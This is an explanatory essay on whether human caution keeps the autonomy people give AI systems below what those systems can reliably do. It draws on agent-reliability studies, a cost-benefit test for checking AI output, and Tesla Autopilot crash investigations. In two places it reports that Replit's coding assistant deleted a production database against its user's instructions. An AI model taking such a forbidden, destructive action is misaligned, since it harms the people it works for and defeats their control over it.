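# Giving AI systems more autonomy than they can handle, and whether human caution limits autonomy

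## The claim that human caution limits AI autonomy

AI systems now steer cars, draft court filings, and write and run software. In each case, somebody decides how much the system may do before a person checks it. That decision may be a menu setting, a company rule, or a choice to look away. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a patrol car inside a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California. The driver told police he had been asleep with the car's Full Self-Driving software on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators have not independently confirmed that the software was active at the moment of impact.

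If the driver's account is accurate, it fits poorly with the common expectation that people will be wary of AI systems, check their work, and give them more freedom only after they have done well for a while. On this view, the autonomy of AI systems will trail their ability, however fast that ability grows. A short name for this supposed tendency is the willingness brake.

If human caution limits how much autonomy AI systems are given, a jump in what AI models can do will affect the world slowly, and people will be watching when the early mistakes happen. Otherwise, safety will depend much more on the companies that build the systems and the authorities that regulate them, because users will not provide that supervision.

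### Autonomy, capability and reliability

"Ability" in that claim conflates capability with reliability. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how often it does a given task without harmful error under the conditions in which people use the system.

One number shows the difference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a research organisation that tests AI models, gives each model a "50% time horizon": the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the figure was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 is therefore capable of software tasks of that length, and somebody who left it alone with ten of them should expect about five failures. (The horizon measures how hard the task is. It does not measure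 how long the model can work alone.)

Those failures are concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who knew beforehand which group a task belonged to could safely delegate quite a lot of work. But models' confidence ratings are an inconsistent guide to whether they have succeeded. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) to rate their confidence after finishing each task. On a simulated customer-service benchmark, recent models' ratings generally separated successes from failures better than those of earlier models. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work, the ratings had not noticeably improved, and those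 of some of the newest models were worse.

The same researchers also ran each task five times to measure consistency. For a task with success rate *p*, they score consistency as (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time; a 90% success rate gives 0.64. Consistency stayed low across all 15 models they tested, the newest of which came out in 2026, and the overall reliability score rose only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in capability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that operate ordinary desktop software, which can complete a task once and then fail when they repeat it. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent, but reliability in the everyday sense defined above also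 requires completing the task.

Autonomy granted is what a system may do without a person checking or approving it first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes autonomy as arising from the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the design of the product. For example, a self-driving car has far more autonomy when its driver is asleep than when the driver is alert, regardless of what the manual permits.

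The autonomy people give a system can be below its capability and still exceed its reliability. Suppose a system sometimes completes tasks that take an expert five hours and almost always completes ten-minute tasks, and a user gives it one-hour tasks without ever checking the results. That user asks for much less than the system can sometimes do, but much more than it can do reliably. So a gap between what models can do and what people let them do, which Anthropic calls "deployment overhang", would not by itself show that people are careful enough. Under the willingness brake, caution is supposed to keep the autonomy granted below what the system could *reliably* handle. This is hard to test. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because an accurate one would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and would be far more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method.

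### Who expects caution to slow delegation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to defending the claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm.

Part of their case is that adoption has been slow. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still ran on simple, decades-old statistical models. They think safety is a major reason, since complex models fail in ways that testing misses. For example, a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of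 its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that comes too late for a useful prediction. Regulation adds further delay in areas like medical devices. And where errors can cause serious harm, developers cannot learn quickly by trial and error, which is why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop while game-playing programs improved in hours.

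The other part of their argument concerns incentives. They predict that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but that the resulting risks will act as "a natural check against ceding too much control", because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth running. Their evidence is the self-driving industry. Waymo, which has the most conservative safety culture, leads the field. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They regard the link between safety and success as causal, though four companies are a small sample. They leave open how much Tesla's approach will hurt the company.

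Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe the caution of hospitals, regulators and firms with money at stake, and say little about the temperament of users. Some of their evidence measures adoption rather than autonomy. They cite a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but the tools accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Even in a profession that adopted AI this slowly, the few members who used it might not check its work at all.

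They also concede that requiring a person to approve every action tends to end with the person acting as a rubber stamp or with a less safe competitor winning. And they accept that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking, wherever firms could push the cost of accidents onto somebody else. Regulation ended those races. The "natural check" therefore seems to work only when whoever skips the checking also pays for the failure. Their view that people can and should stay in control of AI is also partly a prescription, which isn't evidence that people will follow it.

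In *New Paper*, a summary of their reliability research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan predict that reliability will remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it separately from accuracy. For an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting, they think unpredictable failures become tolerable only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten can be a useful assistant if someone reviews its output but unacceptable if no one does. They list reasons they might be wrong, including that a linear extrapolation of their results reaches perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that extrapolation because they expect each tenfold cut in the failure rate to be about as hard as the last. According to Forkast, Bryan Silverthorn, who directs work on agent autonomy at Amazon, similarly told a 2026 conference that the question was whether agents are reliable enough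 to trust with real business processes, not whether they are capable enough.

Unreliability limits a system's autonomy only if the people deploying it restrict it in response, and sometimes they don't. Rabanser and colleagues themselves cite a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice and Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against instructions.

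*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a published reply to the essay, accepts that there is a gap between capability and reliability and that AI spreads slowly into safety-critical work. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down how much AI will matter.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim changes a good deal depending on whose caution does the work.

The universal version of the claim, that caution keeps *every* user within what a system can reliably do, is false because some users are reckless. In March 2026, police in Vacaville, California, stopped a car that had been driving itself through busy streets with a man passed out at the wheel and a four-pack of wine beside him, according to KTVU's *Man passed out in Tesla driving through California city*. Refuting the universal version settles very little, however, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not need it. People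 can be cautious in general even if some are reckless, just as people generally fear heights even though some climb rocks.

The typical-user version of the claim is that most people, though not all, hold back. Surveys are consistent with this. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that half of 1,442 Australian adults would not let an agent do any of ten common activities without checking first. Only 25% would allow even the most acceptable of the ten, adding items to a shopping list. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* describes a survey of 2,000 British adults in which 34% were uncomfortable with an agent having any control. Its headline figure of 84% is less informative because it includes people who would grant moderate access as well as those who would grant low access or none. National Law Review's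 *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* concludes that wider adoption of agents will depend partly on whether people trust them with their accounts and personal information.

But these are answers to hypothetical questions, many of them from people who do not use agents and may never do so. Only 26% of the Australians would even consider using one. Evidence against the typical-user version would be behavioural records showing that ordinary users, doing ordinary tasks, leave systems unchecked where the systems' error rates call for a check. The conclusion also depends on whether one counts people or hours. If nine users each let an agent run unchecked for five minutes a day and a tenth lets one run for eight hours, the typical user is cautious, but the tenth accounts for more than 90% of the unchecked time.

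The institutional version of the claim holds that AI autonomy is limited by the caution of the bodies that control consequential uses, including employers, hospitals, courts, regulators, insurers and AI vendors, rather than by the caution of individual users. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons mostly support this version. A few drivers sleeping at the wheel are not evidence against it. Evidence against it would be a pattern of institutions approving unchecked use that the system's reliability does not support, or setting sensible limits that their own staff ignore without consequence. Epic's sepsis tool can be read as evidence for or against the claim. Its failure helps explain why medicine is slow to adopt complex models, but hospitals were already using it when the failure came to light. However, the tool sent alerts to physicians and did not treat anyone, so hospitals had given it little autonomy.

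One version of the claim can be true when others are false. Employees may be willing to let an agent run unchecked while their employer has disabled the setting, in which case only the institutional version is true. Or most users may be careful while a single large organisation is careless on behalf of millions of customers.

### The argument against the brake

Somebody who doubts that caution limits autonomy needs more than a collection of alarming stories. The argument has four premises:

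1. Users have repeatedly granted AI systems more autonomy than the systems' reliability warranted.
2. Many of them did so despite warnings, so ignorance is not the whole explanation.
3. Such grants are common enough, or consequential enough, to affect how much autonomy is in use.
4. Correction after failures does not bring autonomy back within reliability.

If all four premises are true, people cannot count on human caution to keep the autonomy they grant AI systems below what those systems can reliably handle. If only the first premise is true, the universal version of the claim is false, but the other two versions are not refuted.

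An AI system that runs unsupervised for a long time does not necessarily have more autonomy than it can handle. Fortune (2026) quotes an enthusiast whose agent did eight hours of work while he slept, and reports that early users find such autonomy fragile, unpredictable and laborious to manage. His agent read documents, organised files, drafted project plans and booked travel. He could fix a poor draft in a few minutes the next morning, but a wrong booking may cost him money. Whether either task should have waited for him depends on how often the agent gets it wrong and how easily he can undo the result.

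The premise about warnings answers the objection that people hand over too much only because they don't know the software's limits. If that were the only reason, clearer information would make people cautious enough to limit autonomy, and the failures would be little evidence against caution itself. The argument is therefore best supported by cases in which a person demonstrably knew the limits, from a notice, a training course or an earlier mistake, and still handed over too much, while cases in which the warning was buried in a manual are much weaker evidence.

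The third premise requires excessive grants of autonomy to be either common or consequential, and the two claims need different evidence. Showing that such grants are common requires a count of all the trips, filings or coding sessions in which nothing went wrong, which news reports of failures do not provide. Far fewer cases can show that they are consequential, provided the harm is large or the reckless users account for much of the unsupervised activity.

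The defenders' best reply concerns the premise about correction. Narayanan and Kapoor roughly expect early recklessness, and think it is checked afterwards through lost licences, lost customers and new rules. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, and which led to circuit breakers that halt trading. To defeat this reply, a critic has to show that people carry on much as before after failures, or that limits tighten in one place while unchecked use grows faster elsewhere. A third possibility is that developers make the software reliable enough for the autonomy it already has, without anyone becoming more careful. Neither side should be quick to claim that outcome as support.

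## What counts as handing over too much

Judging whether users have given an AI system more autonomy than its reliability warrants requires a standard. Nobody can check everything, so the standard has to weigh the time and money a check takes against the losses it would prevent. An error rate alone is not enough, because a system that gets one task in ten wrong may be good enough to sort holiday photos but far too unreliable to set drug doses.

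### The checking test

A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a harmful error, *d* is the share of those errors that the check would catch, *L* is the loss to everyone affected if an error gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the expected loss that the check prevents. Over-delegation means leaving a system unchecked when that expected loss exceeds *c*. Under-delegation is the opposite mistake of checking, or withholding work, when the check costs more than it saves.

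Suppose a lawyer has an AI system draft a brief with 20 citations, each of which has a 2% chance of being fabricated. If the errors are independent, the chance that the brief contains at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Reading every cited case takes $300 of the lawyer's time and catches 95% of fabrications. A fabrication that reaches the court costs the lawyer, the client, the opposing side and the court a total of $5,000. The check prevents 0.332 × 0.95 × $5,000, or about $1,580, of expected loss, so a lawyer who skips it to save $300 is over-delegating.

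The software's fabrication rate would have to fall from one citation in 50 to about one in 300 before the check cost more than it saved. But whether the check is worthwhile depends heavily on the assumption that fabrications occur independently. If one brief in 50 contained nothing but invented cases and the rest contained none, each citation would still have a 2% chance of being fabricated, but a brief would also have only a 2% chance of containing any fabrications. If the loss stayed at $5,000, the check would then prevent an average of only $95 in losses per brief.

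Now suppose a programmer lets a coding agent reorganise a private test project, where one command restores the previous version. The chance of an error is still 33%, and reading the changes beforehand still catches 95% of errors. If undoing an error takes $10 worth of the programmer's time, reading the changes prevents about $3 of expected loss, but a few minutes of reading costs more than that. Checking would therefore be under-delegation, even though the agent is as unreliable as the system that wrote the brief.

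People can usually choose between checks of different strength. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of AI agents that pass work along a chain, compares each level of checking with the level below it. For a given error rate in the incoming work, the stronger check is worth having only if the extra errors it catches would cost more than the extra checking. Suppose the lawyer could spend $40 looking up each citation in a database. The lookup would expose invented cases but miss real cases with invented quotations or holdings, so assume it catches 85% of the problems and prevents about $1,410 of expected loss. Also reading every case would prevent another $166 of expected loss but cost another $260, so the lawyer can reasonably stop at the lookup, even though a full reading is much better than no check.

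American negligence law has a similar test. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York, drifted into a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that a barge owner is liable for not taking precautions if their burden is less than the probability of the barge breaking away multiplied by the injury it would cause. Hand's formula has no term for *d*, but the ruling relies on the same idea. The men who adjusted the mooring lines would have ignored the attendant, so he could not have prevented the collision, and his absence did not reduce what the owner could recover for it. But he could have noticed the leak and called for help from tugs with pumps, so the owner bore a third of the losses from the sinking.

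Hand added that the danger varies with place and time, and is greater when a storm threatens. He also accepted that an attendant sometimes has to go ashore. Likewise, the same software may need supervision for one task and not for another, and no general rule about "the AI" will determine which tasks need it.

*L* includes everyone's losses because the person who decides whether to check may bear only a small share of them. If the lawyer expected to pay $500 of the $5,000, the check would save the lawyer only $158, and skipping it would be in the lawyer's own interest. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves a general version of this. In its model, workers who have no psychological biases and know exactly how good the AI is can still delegate too much, because a failure harms them less than it harms their employer.

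### How much checking justifies not checking

In practice *p* is often the hardest of the four quantities to know. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. In its main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but ten hours to clean up if nobody catches it. The first moments of checking are worth the time only if the chance of an error in the draft exceeds 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below that, somebody would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors, and a good benchmark score on other tasks does not replace that audit.

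Most users will never audit 352 drafts, so they will have to guess how reliable the system is, and Lijo's model implies that they should guess low. When the system makes errors often enough, a worker who overestimates its reliability tenfold saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once escaped errors are counted, while a worker who underestimates it tenfold loses only about seven minutes.

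Those figures depend on the assumed search process. More importantly, the distrustful worker in this model still uses the AI but spends too long checking it. Someone who refuses to use it loses the whole benefit, which could easily be worth more than 33.5 minutes. So the asymmetry is a reason to err toward more checking, but not to withhold work from the AI.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

People worried about these two mistakes long before language models existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the technology company Honeywell, divided people's dealings with automation into four categories:

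- **Use** is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- **Misuse** is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions.
- **Disuse** is neglecting or underusing it.
- **Abuse** is what designers and managers do when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the operator with whatever work remains.

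False alarms are a common cause of disuse. If a danger arises on one occasion in a thousand, an alarm that goes off wrongly on only 1% of normal occasions will still give operators about ten false alarms for every real one, and they may well start to ignore it.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* illustrates misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. It illustrates disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

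Over-delegation by a user is a form of misuse. If a manager or designer is responsible for the missing check, it is abuse, and the operator may have done nothing wrong. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can encourage misuse and disuse among operators. Under-delegation overlaps with disuse, but it also covers people who use a system all day and check it more than necessary.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines misuse and disuse in terms close to the checking test. In the report's account, a rational person relies on an automated aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in that situation, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would work out better.

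Their way of measuring misuse does not quite match this definition. In one experiment, participants looked at photographs of terrain for about three quarters of a second each and had to decide whether a soldier was hiding there. They first saw the verdict of a detector that they knew to be right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers counted participants' errors when the detector was wrong as misuse (27%) and their errors when it was right as disuse (13%), and concluded that people misused the detector more. But a participant who can barely see the soldiers should follow a 90% accurate detector every time, and will then be wrong whenever the detector is wrong. The researchers' measure would give this participant a misuse rate of 100%, even though following the detector was sensible.

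Newer definitions also tend to require harm. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds broad agreement that overreliance is typically unintentional, arises from misplaced trust or expectations, and produces measurable failures of judgement or oversight. Over-delegation requires none of these. A driver who knows the limits of driver-assistance software and sleeps anyway is over-delegating, even if the car gets home safely.

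People can over-delegate without misplaced trust, because trust is an attitude and over-delegation is an action. Lee and See point out that other factors, such as workload and self-confidence, also affect whether people rely on automation. A lawyer who thoroughly distrusts an AI-written draft may still file it unread because the deadline is in ten minutes.

### Powerless supervisors, isolated agents and broken instructions

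The test needs care when a person is nominally in charge but cannot do anything. In January 1996, a Washington Metro train under automatic control in a snowstorm failed to stop at Shady Grove station, ran about 470 feet into the rail yard and hit a parked train. The crash killed the operator, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation*, a letter from the federal accident investigators to the transit authority. According to an account published by BLET, a train drivers' union, the operations chief had ordered operators to use manual control only in emergencies because he assumed that heavy manual braking was wearing out the wheels. Standard practice had been to drive by hand in rain or ice.

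If a supervisor cannot intervene in time, *d* is close to zero, and the test correctly implies that this kind of supervision is hardly worthwhile. That does not excuse the arrangement, because the test must also be applied to other checks that might have worked, such as manual driving. Here, manual driving meant some wear on the wheels and more effort for the operators. Ice raised the chance of an overrun without adding much to either. If driving by hand would have made the train more likely to stop, the operations chief over-delegated, which Parasuraman and Riley would call abuse. The operator he had told to leave the controls alone did not over-delegate.

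With coding agents, an arrangement that sounds reckless can be harmless. Auto-approve lets an agent act without asking its user's permission. If the agent is working on a disposable copy of a project, with no network connection and no passwords or customer data, almost any mistake will do little harm. A developer who insists on approving each command by hand in that setting is probably wasting time.

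The developer still needs to check the work before it leaves the isolated environment. Somebody who copies the finished code into live software without testing or reading it faces the full loss again. If the disposable copy contains a working password for the company's real database, the environment is not actually isolated, and *L* has to include the loss of that database.

An agent may also do something its user has forbidden, as Replit's assistant did when it deleted a production database. The user did not grant that autonomy but may still have over-delegated, because a prohibition works only if the agent obeys it, and *p* has to include the chance, judged from the agent's record, that it won't. If the user could have removed the agent's access to the live database in five minutes, even a small chance of disobedience would have made that worth doing. If the product gave the user no way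 to remove the access, responsibility shifts towards its designers.

### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Most people hear about over-delegation only when something has gone wrong, and that distorts their judgement. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of the people who have it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Across pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, students rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and higher after a failure 9% of the time. *Outcomes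 Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, also found that outcomes affect how people rate decisions.

Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". One should judge it by the stakes and the odds.

Whether a lawyer delegated too much can't be judged by whether harm followed. The lawyer who spends $40 on the database lookup and stops there has made a good bet, because on the figures given, reading the cases would have cost more than it was worth. An invented quotation or holding will still get through about 5% of the time, and afterwards it will seem obvious that the lawyer should have read the cases. A lawyer who checks nothing has made a bad bet but will still file a clean brief two times out of three. Most lawyers who do this will face no consequences, and some will presumably conclude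 that checking is a waste of time.

A user can also hand over too much because they were misled. Suppose the vendor tells the lawyer that only 0.2% of citations are fabrications, a tenth of the true rate. The full check then appears to prevent about $186 of expected loss but costs $300, so the lawyer skips it. Baron and Hershey would judge the lawyer's reasoning by what the lawyer knew, and by that standard it was sound. But the system still had more autonomy than its reliability justified, because the check would have prevented $1,580 of expected loss. The lawyer was not careless, and the vendor is mostly to blame. Because the lawyer did not know the software's limits, the case is also weak evidence about human caution.

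Lijo ran a small experiment on this kind of deception, though with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that the drafting system made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true error rate.

Baron and Hershey still accept outcomes as useful evidence in two situations. If a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision. And a series of outcomes can show the odds for similar decisions in future. If each brief had a 33% chance of containing a fabrication, ten clean briefs in a row would happen only about 2% of the time, so a lawyer who saw such a run could reasonably start to trust the software more. But somebody must have checked those briefs for fabrications, because a brief with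 an unnoticed error looks the same as a clean one.

Accident reports seldom reveal *p*, but a precise figure matters less when a check takes little effort and the possible loss is enormous. Suppose staying awake to watch the road for an hour costs a driver $50 in lost sleep, and a fatal crash would cost $10 million (both figures are invented). Watching is worth it if it prevents a crash more than once in 200,000 hours, so a driver who sleeps through the journey is taking too large a risk unless the software is extraordinarily reliable.

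## Drivers who stop watching the road

Driving offers unusually detailed evidence of how people treat software they are supposed to supervise, because cars record what their drivers do and federal agencies investigate the worst crashes. The argument that human caution does not limit autonomy depends partly on whether drivers who stopped watching could have prevented the crash, and whether they knew the software might fail.

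### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the software steers and controls the car's speed, while the driver must watch the road, understand what the software can't do, and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also handles junctions and traffic lights, but Tesla still requires the driver to supervise it.

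Carmakers monitor drivers because attention lapses. The older method measures torque, the slight twisting force that hands put on a steering wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes how this worked on a Tesla in 2018. On a divided highway, at more than 45 mph and behind another vehicle, the driver could apply no torque for three minutes, or more than three miles at 65 mph, before a light flashed on the instrument panel. If the driver still did nothing, a chime sounded 15 seconds later and a second one 10 seconds after that. After another five seconds, the car sounded a continuous chime, turned on its hazard lights and slowed to a stop in its lane. Three audible alerts within an hour disabled Autosteer until the driver restarted the car.

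Torque shows, at best, that somebody is touching the wheel. A driver can hold it while reading a phone, and a driver who is watching the road with a very light grip may register no torque. A camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes comes closer to measuring attention, and Tesla has relied mainly on one inside the cabin since 2024. But Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't work if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 somebody filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia, with two children in the car. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

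### Williston and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. Investigators attributed the inattention to overreliance on the automation, and found that the system's design contributed by letting the car's driver disengage from driving for so long.

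Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1%. It displayed a warning to hold the wheel seven times, and six of those warnings progressed to a chime. Each time he touched the wheel briefly, which reset the sequence, and then let go. He seems to have learned how much contact would keep the software running. His last action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, and he never braked or steered to avoid the truck. On that version of the software, the first warning at highway speed could take one to five minutes to appear, while a UN rule for Europe, due to take effect in 2018, allowed 15 seconds.

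It is less clear what this driver knew. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but Autopilot let him use it on an ordinary highway with junctions. Level 2 systems of the time could not reliably detect vehicles crossing the car's path. Investigators concluded that he did not understand the system's limits, and that he either did not know of the manual's guidance or did not heed it. He had repeated reminders to hold the wheel, but he may never have realised that the car could fail to detect a truck.

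The driver who died in a crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 knew that Autopilot could make steering errors. He was a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple who watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time, and his wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. Four days before the crash he texted a friend, in Chinese, that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". He named an interchange on his way to work, where an exit lane splits off to the left of Highway 101. The NTSB found two incidents in the car's data, on 27 February and 19 March, when Autosteer turned left at what appeared to be that spot. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the error within two seconds.

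On 23 March Autopilot steered left again, into the paved wedge between the exit lane and the main road. No longer behind another vehicle, the car sped up from 62 to 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver did not brake or steer in the almost six seconds between the steering movement and the impact. A strategy game was open on his phone. He had played it during his commute every day that week with Autopilot on, and investigators thought it had most likely distracted him. The car had alerted him to hold the wheel earlier in the trip, but not in the last 15 minutes, even though he took his hands off several times for more than 10 seconds.

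Few real cases fit the checking test as well as this one. Investigators found two similar errors in 15 days of driving data, so before the crash the software seems to have made a dangerous mistake at this interchange on roughly one day in seven. The driver had twice prevented a crash by paying attention, so the check worked. Watching the road through the interchange would have interrupted his game for a few seconds.

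On Monday he was careful enough to catch the error, but on Friday, at the same place and with the same knowledge, he was inattentive. Drivers decide repeatedly during a trip how much autonomy to give the car, and even someone who is usually cautious can decide badly once. He was also unlucky, because another car had wrecked the crash cushion in front of the barrier 11 days earlier and the state had not yet replaced it. Investigators believe he would most likely have survived with a working cushion.

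The NTSB investigated four crashes on Autopilot between 2016 and 2019, and found that the driver's disengagement was critical in all of them. The March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one in Williston. A truck crossed the road, the car went under it and lost its roof, and the NTSB again cited overreliance on Autopilot and a design that permitted it.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

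In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, closed an investigation of Autopilot called EA22002. It had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. About half of these crashes came from reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order. The breakdown below comes from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

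| NHTSA's category | All crashes | Of these, from federal reports (Aug 2022 to Aug 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 68 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 | 92 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 56 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 82 |
| Too little information | 131 | 65 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 50 |
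| Beta version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 60 |
| Other | 37 | 37 |
| Total | 956 | 510 |

The 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people and injured 49, are the best evidence that drivers were not watching the road. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid these crashes or make them less severe. In one of them, in March 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina hit a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA thought an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child.

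For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been in view. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten, for two to five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in eight. In the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. The two samples may not cover exactly the same crashes, but so few hazards appeared at the last moment that lack of time can't explain most of the late braking.

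The other two categories of crash that NHTSA analysed are weaker evidence about attention. In the first, drivers switched off Autosteer by accident, usually by turning the wheel, while cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined most closely, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Some of these drivers probably didn't realise that Autosteer was off, so they misunderstood what the car was doing rather than deciding to trust it. In the second, the car lost grip on a slippery road and usually left its lane almost immediately, so watching closely might not have helped much. Those drivers' mistake was using Autopilot in conditions where Tesla recommended against it.

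NHTSA concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, and that this gap led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse appears to have played a role.

The word "foreseeable" puts part of the responsibility on Tesla. The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's monitoring criteria, so they could stop paying attention without tricking the system. NHTSA found that, compared with other makers' systems, Autopilot combined weak monitoring with unusually permissive operation. When drivers tried to steer, Autosteer resisted and then shut off, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the investigation found misuse by drivers and abuse by the designer. Tesla disagreed with the analysis,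 according to Digital Trends, but recalled the cars to strengthen the controls.

If drivers watch the road only when a strict monitor makes them, the monitor limits the car's autonomy rather than the drivers' own caution. This is true even if a badly designed product defeated that caution, as someone who believes in human caution could argue.

Like news reports, the file leaves out trips where nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often drivers stop watching. It also leaves out some crashes, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

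### What regular users say they do

Surveys at least reach drivers who have not crashed. For *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems by phone and online. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users of all three also said they were more likely to eat, text or do something else unrelated to driving with the system on than when driving unassisted.

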